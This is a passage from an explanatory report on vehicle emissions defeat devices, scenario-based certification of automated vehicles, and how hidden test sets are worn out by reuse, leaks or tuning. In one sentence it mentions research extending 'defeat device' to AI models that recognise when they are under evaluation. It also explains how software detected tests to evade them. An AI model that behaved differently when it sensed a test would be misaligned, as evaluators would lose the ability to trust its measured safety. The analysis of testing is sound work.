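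The on-road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a factor. For NOx the factor was initially 2.1, so a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road against a laboratory limit of 80. It fell to 1.43 in 2020 and later to 1.1. The margin exists partly because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, but 2.1 was far more than measurement error required and gave manufacturers time to adapt. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) lowered the margins after the European Commission's research centre reviewed how accurate the instruments had become.

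The same regulation covers auxiliary emission strategies, which are alternative settings that a car uses in place of its base strategy in particular conditions, for instance to protect the engine. Manufacturers must now provide a formal documentation package that lets an independent tester work out whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or possibly from a defeat device. National authorities and qualified outside testers can ask for this package. Newer cars must also carry an indicator, readable through the standard diagnostic socket, that shows when an auxiliary strategy is running. Each year the Commission must publish a list of any strategies that authorities have rejected.

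US law already required manufacturers to describe such devices, and Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler did not describe theirs. A dishonest company could do the same in Europe and program the indicator to stay off. But the European rules make the omission easier to prove. If a tester measures high emissions while the indicator shows the base strategy, the manufacturer has to explain a result that is inconsistent with its own documents.

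### Tuning to a test and detecting it

A car can do well in an emissions test and badly on the road without recognising the test, if its engineers designed the emission controls around the test conditions. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes suspected cases in which cars used the maximum flow of recirculated exhaust only under engine conditions found in the old European test. The two cars it covers polluted much more in routine city driving and after small changes in air temperature. Volkswagen's software instead detected the test and changed the car's behaviour in response.

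Changing the test values is a good defence against tuning, and the changes can be small. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers drove a car on a wavy version of the European profile that stayed within 14 kilometres per hour of the original. NOx emissions rose to about 3.24 times their previous level. A second variation, which stayed within 15 kilometres per hour, changed emissions by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. A tester who had tried only the second would have seen little wrong, so one variation is not enough.

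Whether new test values also expose a detector depends on which signals it uses. Volkswagen's detector mostly used time and distance, so an unfamiliar speed profile would take the car out of all seven corridors and trigger the road settings during the test. Contag and colleagues found that software in the Fiat 500X, a small European SUV, cleaned the NOx catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, around the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. Changing the speeds in a short test would not expose this timer, but a 90-minute drive would.

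Software that relied only on a motionless steering wheel to detect a test could recognise any test on rollers, even if the speed profile were secret. Testing the car on the road removes that signal, but software could in principle look for signs of the measuring equipment, which adds weight and attaches to the exhaust pipe. Varying the test defeats detection only if the software cannot tell the test from normal use. A manufacturer can then be sure of passing only by keeping the emission controls on all the time, which was the purpose of the law.

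Examiners can also inspect the software. Contag and colleagues' automated search was at least a hundred times faster than testing on a dynamometer, but it looked for speed corridors like Volkswagen's and was not designed to find a timer like Fiat's. The search worked because engineers had written the code that recognised the test as explicit rules, which learned systems may lack. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) extends the term "defeat device" to AI, including models that recognise when they are under evaluation.

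## MUSICC: a scenario library shared by a regulator and developers

Between April 2018 and March 2020, the UK's Department for Transport backed the Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (MUSICC), a library of driving situations for regulators and developers of self-driving cars to share. The situations had adjustable values, so a developer could know every kind of test without knowing the exact numbers its car would face. By contrast, engineers preparing a car for an emissions test knew the speed it had to hold at every second.

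It remained a proof of concept. Myers and Saigol, two members of the project team, wrote in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) that to their knowledge nobody had yet used it in a real test of an automated driving system. It is still a useful example because the team published every step, from the description of a situation to the rule that turns thousands of results into a verdict.

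### Who took part and what they wanted

Connected Places Catapult, one of a network of British innovation centres, led the project with the department and acted as a neutral go-between. Carmakers, software suppliers, developers of driving systems, test sites and insurers sat on an advisory group. More than 50 organisations in 12 countries tried the beta version.

*Extending automotive certification processes to handle autonomous vehicles* (Saigol, 2019) sets out what a regulator needs from such a test. The test should vary at random so that carmakers cannot design to it, but anyone should be able to repeat a given run. It should also work with any design of system and favour no developer. Saigol expected examiners to have no access to the software, partly because carmakers were reluctant to give it. Without access, an examiner cannot search the code, which is how researchers found Volkswagen's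 test detector, or test the car's vision separately from its decisions.

The argument for testing in simulation rests on a calculation that Saigol quotes from RAND, an American research institute. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to demonstrate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Most of that driving would also be uninformative, because a mature system rarely fails on an empty road, so a scenario library lets the examiner test chosen situations instead.

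*Vision for MUSICC* (Saigol, 2019), a talk given three months after the second 737 MAX crash, used the Boeing case to argue for independent certification. In the first version of the plan, however, developers would query the library, run the simulations themselves and store the results for a regulator to audit. The team expected an independent body to take over running the tests later.

### One cut-in, from a sentence to a score

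MUSICC took its three scenario levels (functional, logical and concrete) from PEGASUS, a German research project. The logical level is the parameterised scenario, and a simulator can run only concrete scenarios. The example below is a cut-in, with illustrative values that keep the arithmetic simple.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car. |
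| Logical | The automated car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and lanes are 3.5 metres wide. The other car's speed is between 18 and 28.5 metres per second, its sideways speed between 0.5 and 1.5, and the gap between 0.2 and 2 seconds. |
| Concrete | The other car travels at 24 metres per second and moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The gap is 1 second, or 30 metres. |

MUSICC stored each logical scenario as two files. One contained a complete concrete case in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing how traffic moves. The other listed the parameter ranges and how likely each value was. OpenSCENARIO lets developers who use different simulators load the same situation, and the Catapult helped to develop version 1.0 of it during the project. Functional scenarios existed only as tags that linked logical scenarios derived from the same description, so a British and a French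 version of the cut-in could share a tag.

Each scenario listed the conditions it applied to, so users could search by operational design domain. The developer of a motorway system would find the cut-in scenario, but the developer of a slow city shuttle would not. The search was basic, and the Catapult concluded that specifying conditions such as "trunk roads, but only where there are no roundabouts" called for a richer language, which the industry would have to develop together.

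The software could then draw values from the ranges and write as many concrete scenarios as the user wanted. Although the draw is random, each scenario is a file with fixed numbers that anyone can run again, which reconciles Saigol's two demands. The exact settings are also unknown until the draw, which is one of several ways to keep part of a test private.

The team extended CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to download scenarios from the library and log data such as speeds, distances and time to collision. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. In the concrete cut-in, the automated car closes on the other at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision starts at 5 seconds.

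Suppose the automated car brakes only once the other car is fully in its lane, after 3.5 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 9 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the automated car matches the other car's speed in one second. It avoids a collision, but ends up only 6 metres, or a quarter of a second, behind.

A short program stored with each logical scenario read the log and scored the run. Because the log was separate from the simulator, a regulator could change a rule and rescore old runs without repeating them, unless the new rule needed data missing from the log. In this run, the program would find no collision but record a low-severity mark for the thin margin.

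A second draw might set the gap at 0.6 seconds, or 18 metres. With the same late braking, the automated car hits the other after 3 seconds, before it starts to brake. If the program considers the other driver's behaviour reasonable, the crash breaks a rule that allows no exceptions, and the whole system fails. But if its scoring script counts a gap below, say, 0.8 seconds as unreasonable, the crash only lowers the system's score, as one severe result among many runs.

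### Hard rules and risk rules

Myers and Saigol list five things that an automated driver should do:

- never cause a collision
- allow for unreasonable behaviour by others
- obey traffic rules
- leave reasonable safety margins
- be considerate to other road users

Myers and Saigol turn the first into a hard rule. When everyone else behaves reasonably, the system may never break this rule or any traffic rule. A violation in even one run fails the system because it reveals a design flaw. They leave open whether a regulator should ever accept a system with a known flaw.

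The rest become risk rules, because a good driver sometimes accepts a smaller harm to avoid a larger one, for instance by briefly following too closely instead of braking hard. Traffic rules also become risk rules when another road user behaves unreasonably. Each run receives a severity level, and the verdict depends on how often each level occurs across many runs.

Alternatively, the regulator could require the system to do at least as well as a reference driver in every scenario. The United Nations rules for lane keeping use modelled human drivers in a similar way. Myers and Saigol object that the regulator would have to write and verify its own driving algorithm, and that developers might have to copy it to pass. The British developer FiveAI proposed another option, a "Digital Highway Code" that would give a measurable specification of good driving for all situations. Myers and Saigol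 thought this powerful but too far off, and wrote rules for each scenario instead.

For the risk rules, the regulator first decides how often it will tolerate an outcome of a given severity or worse, per hour of driving. The words "or worse" matter, since otherwise a system that was about to fail for thin margins could improve its score by crashing. The regulator also needs the exposure, which is how often the situation arises per hour. Then:

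acceptable share of runs = tolerable rate ÷ exposure

Suppose the regulator tolerates one life-threatening outcome in 10 million hours. If cut-ins like the one above happen twice an hour, the acceptable share is 1 in 20 million runs. For a rarer situation that arises once in 100 hours, the acceptable share rises to 1 in 100,000.

The formula works only if each concrete case appears in the runs about as often as it does on the road. Exposure is also hard to measure. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to estimate it from recorded driving. One data set it mentions covers 6,000 kilometres, or 100 hours at an average of 60 km/h, so a situation that arises once in 1,000 hours would probably not appear. If an estimate of exposure is ten times too low, the acceptable share will be ten times too high.

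The tolerable rate also applies to each functional scenario separately. With 500 scenarios, the total tolerable rate would be 500 times the rate set for one, and splitting a scenario in two would double the rate tolerated for it. Whoever draws up the list therefore helps decide how much risk the public bears, even if someone else sets the rate.

### How many clean runs are enough

For an example situation that occurs on most journeys, Myers and Saigol set the acceptable share of the most serious outcomes at 1 in 10 million, based on a UK rate of about 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours driven.

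Suppose a system completes 10 million simulated runs with no serious outcome. A system that only just misses the standard would average about one such outcome in that many runs, and the chance that it would have none is about 0.37. Statisticians usually want this probability, called P, to be below 0.05 before they accept a claim, so 10 million clean runs do not show that the system is safe.

Each further 10 million clean runs multiplies the probability by 0.37. It falls to 0.14 at 20 million and to just under 0.05 at 30 million, so the developer needs about 30 million clean runs. One serious outcome raises the requirement to about 47 million runs. The RAND estimate uses the same arithmetic. Its fleet would cover about 274 million miles, roughly three times the distance at which one death is expected.

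Simulation makes this many runs possible, but they still take considerable computing time. If each cut-in takes ten seconds to simulate, 30 million runs take nine and a half years on one computer, or three and a half days on a thousand. Those runs cover only one functional scenario and one version of the software, which the developer may update a month later.

A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and pass the system unless the tests show that it is unsafe. Myers and Saigol consider 10 million runs with two serious outcomes, twice the acceptable number, and give P = 0.18. This is the chance of exactly two, but the usual test uses the chance of two or more, which is 0.26. Their conclusion stands, because both figures are well above 0.05 and two failures could easily be bad luck.

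Myers and Saigol note that zero to two failures in 10 million runs leave the system neither provably safe nor provably unsafe. The correct calculation shows that three failures are also inconclusive, because a system at the tolerable rate would have at least a three-failure result with P = 0.08. Four failures are enough to judge the system unsafe, since the probability of at least four is 0.02. However, a system that causes serious outcomes at twice the tolerable rate would have four or more in 10 million runs only about one time in seven.

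Requiring proof of safety also has a drawback, because a system ten times safer than the limit still has about a one in four chance of at least one serious outcome in 30 million runs, and would then need more testing. Myers and Saigol describe both approaches without choosing between them. For the rarest and worst outcomes, the choice determines most verdicts, because the evidence seldom shows whether a system meets the limit.

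There are several ways to reduce the number of runs:

- An examiner can spend more of them on demanding scenarios, since the rule does not fix how many runs each functional scenario receives.
- Importance sampling goes further. It deliberately draws hard cases too often, then gives each a smaller weight in the total to correct for this.
- Myers and Saigol also suggest watching minor outcomes, such as thin margins, on the common safety principle that minor accidents rise and fall with major ones. At a tolerable share of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 clean runs are enough. But this helps only where the minor and major failures have the same causes. A car that keeps perfect distances could still fail to see a pedestrian.

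### How the choice of parameters changes the verdict

In the cut-in above, the other car keeps a constant speed. Suppose instead that its driver brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, while moving across. After 3.5 seconds the gap is under 3 metres instead of 9, and the cars are closing at 9.5 metres per second instead of 6. The late-braking car, which previously ended up 6 metres behind, now crashes. No number of runs would reveal this crash if the logical scenario had no parameter for the other car's braking.

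De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much such simplifications matter. They used HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases in which the car ahead braked firmly.

The recordings contained no near-collisions, so the researchers ran each case at ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. In place of an automated car, they used four driver models, all intended to represent a skilled and attentive human. The table shows how often each model crashed when the other vehicles moved exactly as recorded.

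| Driver model | How it reacts | Cut-in crashes (3,620 runs) | Cut-out crashes (8,190 runs) | Lead-car braking crashes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | Brakes 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | Brakes harder, 0.6 seconds after the time to collision falls below 2 seconds | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Brakes once the car ahead is too close both lengthwise and sideways | 266 | 21 | 6 |
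| Fuzzy Safety Model | Brakes early but only gently | 387 | 23 | 15 |

When the car ahead brakes, the first model crashes in nearly half the runs and the third in about one in 800, because the first two react late and ignore the other car's deceleration. If a regulator used a modelled human as its benchmark, its standard would depend heavily on which model it picked.

The researchers then replaced each recorded movement with a simplified version described by a few parameters, ran it again and compared the verdicts. They did this for three criteria:

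- The car does not collide.
- The time to collision stays above 1 second.
- The brake threat number stays below 0.8. This number measures how hard it would be to avoid a crash by braking, and above 1 it is impossible.

They gave each simplification an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded version that the simplified version also produces. Precision is the share of the simplified version's failures that also occur in the recorded version. F1 is 1 when the two versions agree on every failure and falls towards 0 if either recall or precision is poor.

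The researchers first described cut-ins much as the United Nations lane-keeping rules do, using the two cars' speeds and the other car's sideways speed. Adding the other car's average acceleration improved the scores. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the scores much worse, because the driver had less time to react and failed in cases that were harmless on the real road. The best results mostly came from sets of four or five parameters that a statistical method extracted from the recordings.

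For cut-outs, the simplified tests often erred in the more dangerous direction, by missing failures. Versions with constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change missed most of the failures of the two more cautious drivers, so their F1 scores were almost zero. For the two late-braking drivers, F1 scores were high only with versions that included accelerations.

When the car ahead braked, the United Nations version, which uses a steady deceleration, also did poorly in most cases, mainly by missing failures. Five extracted parameters worked best. Every version scored a perfect 1 for the Reg157 driver on time to collision and brake threat, but that driver failed both criteria in 4,819 of 4,820 runs, so almost any description of the scenario would have given the same verdicts.

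Each added parameter makes it harder to estimate how often particular combinations occur and to cover them all in testing, so De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that using fewer may sometimes be the right choice. They recommend that a regulator require developers to justify their parameters for the system and criteria at hand, and suggest running some recorded cases unsimplified as a check. Their experiment shows that the choice of parameters, which looks like a technicality, can determine whether a system meets a pass mark. However, it covers only motorways and uses simple driver models, so it does not show how much the choice would matter for a real automated car in a city.

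### Whether the simulator is believable

Running more tests reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too well, all 30 million runs contain the same error. According to Saigol, a simulator has to model the physical surroundings, ideally in detail finer than a millimetre, as well as the car's own sensors, the weather and the behaviour of other people.

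De Gelder and colleagues describe three places where researchers usually measure the gap between simulation and reality: the vehicle model, the simulated sensor data and the resulting behaviour. The scenario itself is a fourth source of the gap, because it omits details. For example, a scenario file may not include the colour of nearby buildings, which changes the background of a camera image and might affect a learned vision system.

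A simulation can also look realistic to people and still mislead the software. The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* describes a research project that addresses the lack of a standard way to measure the fidelity of synthetic data for testing a car's perception. The researchers want to judge fidelity by how a machine-learning model responds to simulated and real images, since that response determines how the car drives.

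Crude simulators can still find faults. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) cites earlier work in which a low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. An engineer can check a simulated failure on a test track and discard it if it does not happen there. A simulated pass gives the engineer no specific fault to check, so a regulator who counts passes needs a much better simulator than a developer who looks for faults.

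British regulators now require this. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance for companies that want to run cars without a safety driver, says that any virtual testing used in development must be "suitable for its application". Assessors refer to a draft United Nations regulation when judging this. Applicants must make a safety case arguing that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, so they have to justify the simulator as part of their own evidence.

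### What became of the library

The department's next project with the Catapult was CertiCAV, which produced a framework for assuring how automated vehicles behave. Connected Places Catapult's *Getting safety metrics right for connected and autonomous vehicles* describes open-source software from March 2021 that downloads scenarios from a database, runs them in a simulator and evaluates the results, much as MUSICC's extension to CARLA had done. Saigol, the technical lead, concluded that collisions and time to collision were inadequate measures on their own. Connected Places Catapult's *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021) presents the main CertiCAV paper as a thought-piece that does not necessarily represent the government's views.

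The Catapult continued to maintain MUSICC's code. A developer can install a private copy, keep its own scenarios behind its firewall and still synchronise with the regulator's set. This keeps the developer's scenarios private but does not hide the regulator's scenarios from the developer.

In June 2019, Britain also proposed that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules consider an international scenario database for regulators, separate from those that companies were building. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019), France supported the idea, Japan said the forum shared the vision and Germany warned that such a database would be difficult to establish. By November 2023, the forum's working group on validation had decided not to build a catalogue itself because it lacked the time, and it expected that maintaining one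 would be difficult. Britain was by then still considering whether the forum needed a catalogue, and asked who would maintain it.

Safety Pool, a database run by the University of Warwick and Deepen AI, came closer to MUSICC's aim of a library in regular use. It opened to the public in September 2022 and held more than 250,000 scenarios. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick said in an interview that more than 500 organisations had joined (James, 2023, *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*). An organisation can read the public section freely, but it must contribute scenarios to earn credits for the restricted section and cannot buy access.

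Credits give a company a reason to share with competitors the hard cases it had paid to discover, whereas MUSICC relied on goodwill. They do not solve the regulator's problem of choosing tests. Khastgir rejects the idea of a "golden set" of scenarios for all systems, because each system needs tests that suit its operational design domain and design. Safety Pool's software picks values from each scenario's ranges to try to reveal failures. These tests are good at finding faults, but their failure rate cannot be used directly in Myers and Saigol's formula, which assumes that the runs reflect ordinary traffic.

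Warwick has also used Safety Pool in work for the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's type approval authority, on an approval scheme for automated vehicles. That work includes training for the agency's engineers and methods for selecting scenarios.

Other countries built their own libraries, including StreetWise in the Netherlands, ADScene in France and Sakura in Japan. As a result, a developer who wants to sell across Europe may face different formats and different definitions of a cut-in. SUNRISE, a European Union project that ended in August 2025, developed a framework to address this by querying many databases at once and sending each scenario to a suitable simulator, test track or mixture of the two. According to CORDIS, the Commission's site for research results, the project's recommended set of simulation tools includes a component for validating the simulation models.

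A successor called SYNERGIES, with a budget of about €18.6 million, launched its platform in July 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026) describes a shared space for scenarios, searchable by operational design domain, and a marketplace for tools. The platform connects databases that stay with their owners, so no single body has to maintain everything. This avoids the question that stalled the United Nations catalogue, but leaves open who decides whether a contributed scenario is good enough for an official test. According to CORDIS's *Real and synthetic scenarios*, the project's first progress report, SYNERGIES gives priority to city and country roads, where researchers know far less about the relevant situations than they do for motorways.

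SYNERGIES also plans to include scenarios that AI generates. Hodge and colleagues describe one way to do this, using laptop software that tests autonomous systems in simulation. One language model writes a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of its environment. A second criticises the scenario so that the first can refine it, and a simulator then runs the result. If the run exposes a weakness, the software generates similar scenarios; otherwise, it tries a different kind. The method found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline techniques they compared it with.

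An AI-generated edge case has no recorded frequency, so a regulator cannot calculate an acceptable share of failures for it. A single failure could still show that the driving system breaks a hard rule, provided that the simulator is accurate and the other road users behave reasonably.

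## Why some scenarios are kept private, and what wears that protection out

Saigol wants a regulator's test to be unpredictable but repeatable, and MUSICC achieved both by saving its random draws as files. Saving the draws does not settle how much of the test a developer may know in advance. Saigol also wants companies to regard the test as fair, which becomes harder as the regulator hides more.

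A fully public test has a weakness when the driver is a learned system. *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, a report by Regnier, Piperno and colleagues from a French research project on approving vehicles that use AI, warns that a catalogue of critical scenarios "will be known/learned by AI" and will lack the rare ones.

### What a regulator can hide

A regulator can hide the specific values in a test, the range they come from, or a whole kind of scenario. The table uses the cut-in from the MUSICC example, with published ranges of 0.2 to 2 seconds for the gap and 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second for the sideways speed.

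| What stays private | Example | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from a public range | A gap of 0.73 seconds | A system that has memorised the published tests | A system that copes only within the published range |
| The range | A sideways speed of 2 metres per second | Tuning that stops at the published limits | A system that handles cut-ins and little else |
| A kind of scenario | A second pedestrian follows the first into the road | A system that knows only the published catalogue | Anything the examiners did not think of |

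Keeping only the test values private is the mildest form of secrecy. The developer still knows everything the system has to handle and can rehearse the whole range in simulation, which is what the regulator wants. DGITM's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* (2024), a method paper from a directorate of the French transport ministry, notes in passing that randomising scenarios keeps the number of tests small while still giving designers an incentive to cover many situations.

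A private range is harder to justify to a company that fails, because nobody told it how fast the other cars would move. The regulator can publish a principle instead of the numbers. DGITM uses "reasonably foreseeable", meaning any situation a system is likely to meet in its operational design domain.

Letting the developer set the limits is worse. DGITM points out that if designers may leave out the hazards their system cannot handle, the system will be shown to be safe by definition. The paper calls this "streetlight syndrome", after the man who looks for his keys only where there is light.

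When the type of scenario is kept private, a test can expose the most weaknesses, and companies have the most reason to dispute it. Regnier and colleagues planned several such scenarios by altering standard pedestrian and cyclist tests. In one, two dummies cross and one of them stops before the point of impact. In another, a vehicle drives ahead of the car under test when the pedestrian crosses. The standard tests use one dummy and an empty lane, so an engineer who had prepared only for them would not have prepared for these changes.

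None of this stops a system from recognising that it is under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

### Two systems and 1,500 tests

Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 tests and keeps another 500 that no developer has seen. Two systems take all of them.

| | Public tests passed | Private tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| System B | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

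B looks slightly better than A on the public tests alone. If B's 99 per cent score reflected general ability, it would fail about five private tests, but it fails 100.

Chance cannot explain the 19-point gap. The standard error of a pass rate, which measures how much the rate typically varies from one random set of tests to another, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n the number of tests. For B's private score, that is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500, or about 1.8 percentage points, so most other sets of 500 tests drawn in the same way would put B between 76 and 84 per cent. The gap is more than ten standard errors.

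The private tests might be harder. A's equal scores are evidence against that, but A is only one system, and the private tests might suit its design. A better safeguard is to write all 1,500 tests first and choose at random which 1,000 to publish. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, and a gap as large as B's must come from what the developer did with the published tests.

The random split works only for private values. If the regulator hides a range or a kind of scenario, the private tests differ from the public ones by design, so a lower score on the private tests may mean that they are harder rather than that the developer tuned the system to the public ones.

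### How repeated use wears out a hidden set

Now suppose that B's developer submits 20 versions and the regulator counts only the best score. Every version would pass 80 per cent of such tests in the long run, but each scores a little above or below that by luck. The highest of 20 scores averages about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the recorded score is about 83 per cent, although no version is better than the others.

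If the pass mark is 83 per cent, a single version has about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching it, but the chance that at least one of 20 versions does is almost two in three. This assumes that luck affects each version independently. Versions of the same system tend to fail the same tests, so the real increase would be smaller.

A regulator can correct for this, for example by raising the pass mark, if the developer fixes all 20 versions in advance. The correction fails when each version depends on the previous result. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a hidden test set gives a reliable estimate only while the system is independent of it. Once a team changes its system in response to a score, the two are no longer independent, and the reported score can keep rising while true performance stays the same.

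Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a hidden test set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 practice records and 10,000 hidden ones. Each record had random values for 10,000 variables and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to go with the label in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a predictor. On the hidden set, the predictor scored over 63 per cent. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the hidden records to confirm thousands of small choices, even though it never trained on them in the ordinary sense.

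The damage depends on how much each answer reveals, as Dwork and colleagues argue. Ten pass-or-fail answers have at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer who reacts to them can arrive at no more than 1,024 different next versions. If each version has a small chance of a misleading score, the chance that the submitted one has a misleading score is at most 1,024 times as large.

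With 500 private tests, a standard bound limits the chance that a fixed system's score overstates its true pass rate by ten points or more to about 1 in 22,000. After the developer has received ten pass-or-fail answers, the limit rises to about 1 in 20. An exact score reveals far more than one pass-or-fail answer because it can take any of 501 values. Two exact scores allow about 251,000 combinations, which is too many for the bound to guarantee anything. These are worst cases, and few developers would exploit the answers so efficiently, but they show why a regulator should think before giving developers detailed scores.

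### Ways to slow the wear

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, restricts how often teams can submit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores they see. It also splits the hidden data, using one part for the running ranking and the other for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015) calculated in *The Ladder* that the error of a continuously updated leaderboard like Kaggle's can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 20 submissions to 2,000 would multiply the worst-case error by ten. With their alternative method, it would rise by only about a third.

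Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is five points and B's first version gets 80 per cent. Later versions that score 81 or 83 by luck are also reported as 80. The chance that any of the 19 remaining attempts scores above 85 and changes the record is less than 1 in 20. However, a real improvement of three points also goes unrecorded. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that needs no hand-picked margin and reports a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant.

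Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares the practice score with the hidden one. If the two are close, as with System A, the developer learns only that they agree. B's scores are far apart, so its developer would receive the hidden score with random noise added, perhaps 79 or 81. The examiner gives a fixed number of these noisy scores, then stops answering. In the coin-toss experiment, the method prevented the false 63 per cent.

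Hardt puts the number of times an examiner can safely reuse a hidden set at roughly the square of its size, so doubling the set would allow about four times as many uses. Regulators should read this as a description of how the limit grows, not as a quota. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof, guaranteeing 20 answers to within ten points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes more than a million hidden items. They did not intend those values for direct use, and used much looser settings in their own experiment.

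Eventually the regulator has to retire old tests and write new ones. It can publish the retired tests so developers can check them for mistakes and use them for practice. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) do much of this for a benchmark of 100 computer games that AI systems play. They publish 10 per cent of the games, keep the rest private and plan to keep adding new ones. They checked that the published games were about as difficult as the whole set.

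Other designers deliberately make the public part easier. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules an AI agent must work out by playing. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, reports that an agent completed every level of the 25 public games with about 99 per cent of human efficiency. He reads this as "public-set saturation only", because the model was newer than the games and he had not tested it on hidden ones. The designers had described the public games as an easier demonstration set and reserved the hidden ones for claims about general ability, so part of any drop in the agent's performance on the hidden games would be intentional.

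In practice, the protection can wear out much more slowly than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the running and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which many teams had repeatedly tested against the same hidden data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Hardt's later book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked.

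The Kaggle results are good evidence that ordinary reuse does limited harm, but they are less reassuring for a regulator. Contestants knew that a separate set, used only once, would decide the final ranking, so a team that tuned its model to the running scores could expect to lose. A carmaker that needs only one pass on a reused set has no such reason to avoid tuning to it.

### Experiments with leaked and altered tests

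Reusing a hidden test set reveals information about it slowly, while a leak can reveal all of it at once. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured what happens when a language model's training text contains the test. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems, and trained models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of that test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

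With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The researchers then tried rewording the problems with the same numbers, and keeping the wording but changing the numbers. With either change, scores fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, at most 0.04 per cent, whatever the number of copies. The models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it, and changing the numbers alone was enough to show this.

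The models were trained on a very large amount of test material. The test is about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) long, so 100 copies made up roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2 per cent of the largest's. The models were also too small to solve the problems without memorising the answers. The experiment therefore shows clearly what pure memorisation looks like, but not how much a leak would raise a capable system's score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and that they used only one benchmark.

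One result suggests that regulators can't reliably detect leaks from pass rates alone. Training on even a single leaked copy barely changed the models' scores, but it helped almost all of them predict the text of the solutions better than any amount of training on clean text could, according to the researchers' fitted curves.

Driving software can come to depend on familiar test scenarios even when none have leaked. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, the simulator that MUSICC also used. One route in each pair contained a standard CARLA scenario, and the other had the same location and traffic but with one deliberate change, drawn from 17 new classes of scenario. They ran seven learned driving models on every route three times and averaged the results.

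Success rates fell by 22.8 per cent on average. One model that drove from camera images dropped from 79 to 55 per cent. To check that the altered routes were solvable, the researchers ran a rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data, and its success rate went from 97 to about 95 per cent. They had extended this driver to handle the new scenarios, so its result shows that the altered routes were possible, though not that they were equally difficult.

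The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. For the four models that drove well on the familiar routes, the researchers combined success rate and driving score into one figure:

| What changed | Example | Average fall in the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour required | A road completely blocked by trucks | 53.6% |
| An obstacle to steer around | Roadworks without the usual warning sign | 33.6% |
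| Something to slow down for | An animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Objects that do not matter | Roadworks in the next lane | Minor |

One model's score for avoiding roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. The simulator gave this model the exact positions of the objects, so poor vision was not the cause. All four models drove into a wall placed across the road. In most cases, the wall had a picture of a road printed on it. Keeping the test values private would probably not have exposed these faults, because every version of the standard roadworks scenario would still have included the cones.

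CARLA is only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads. The models are also research systems, some several years old. But the paired design makes it hard to attribute the drops to the location or the traffic.

### Objections from developers and regulators

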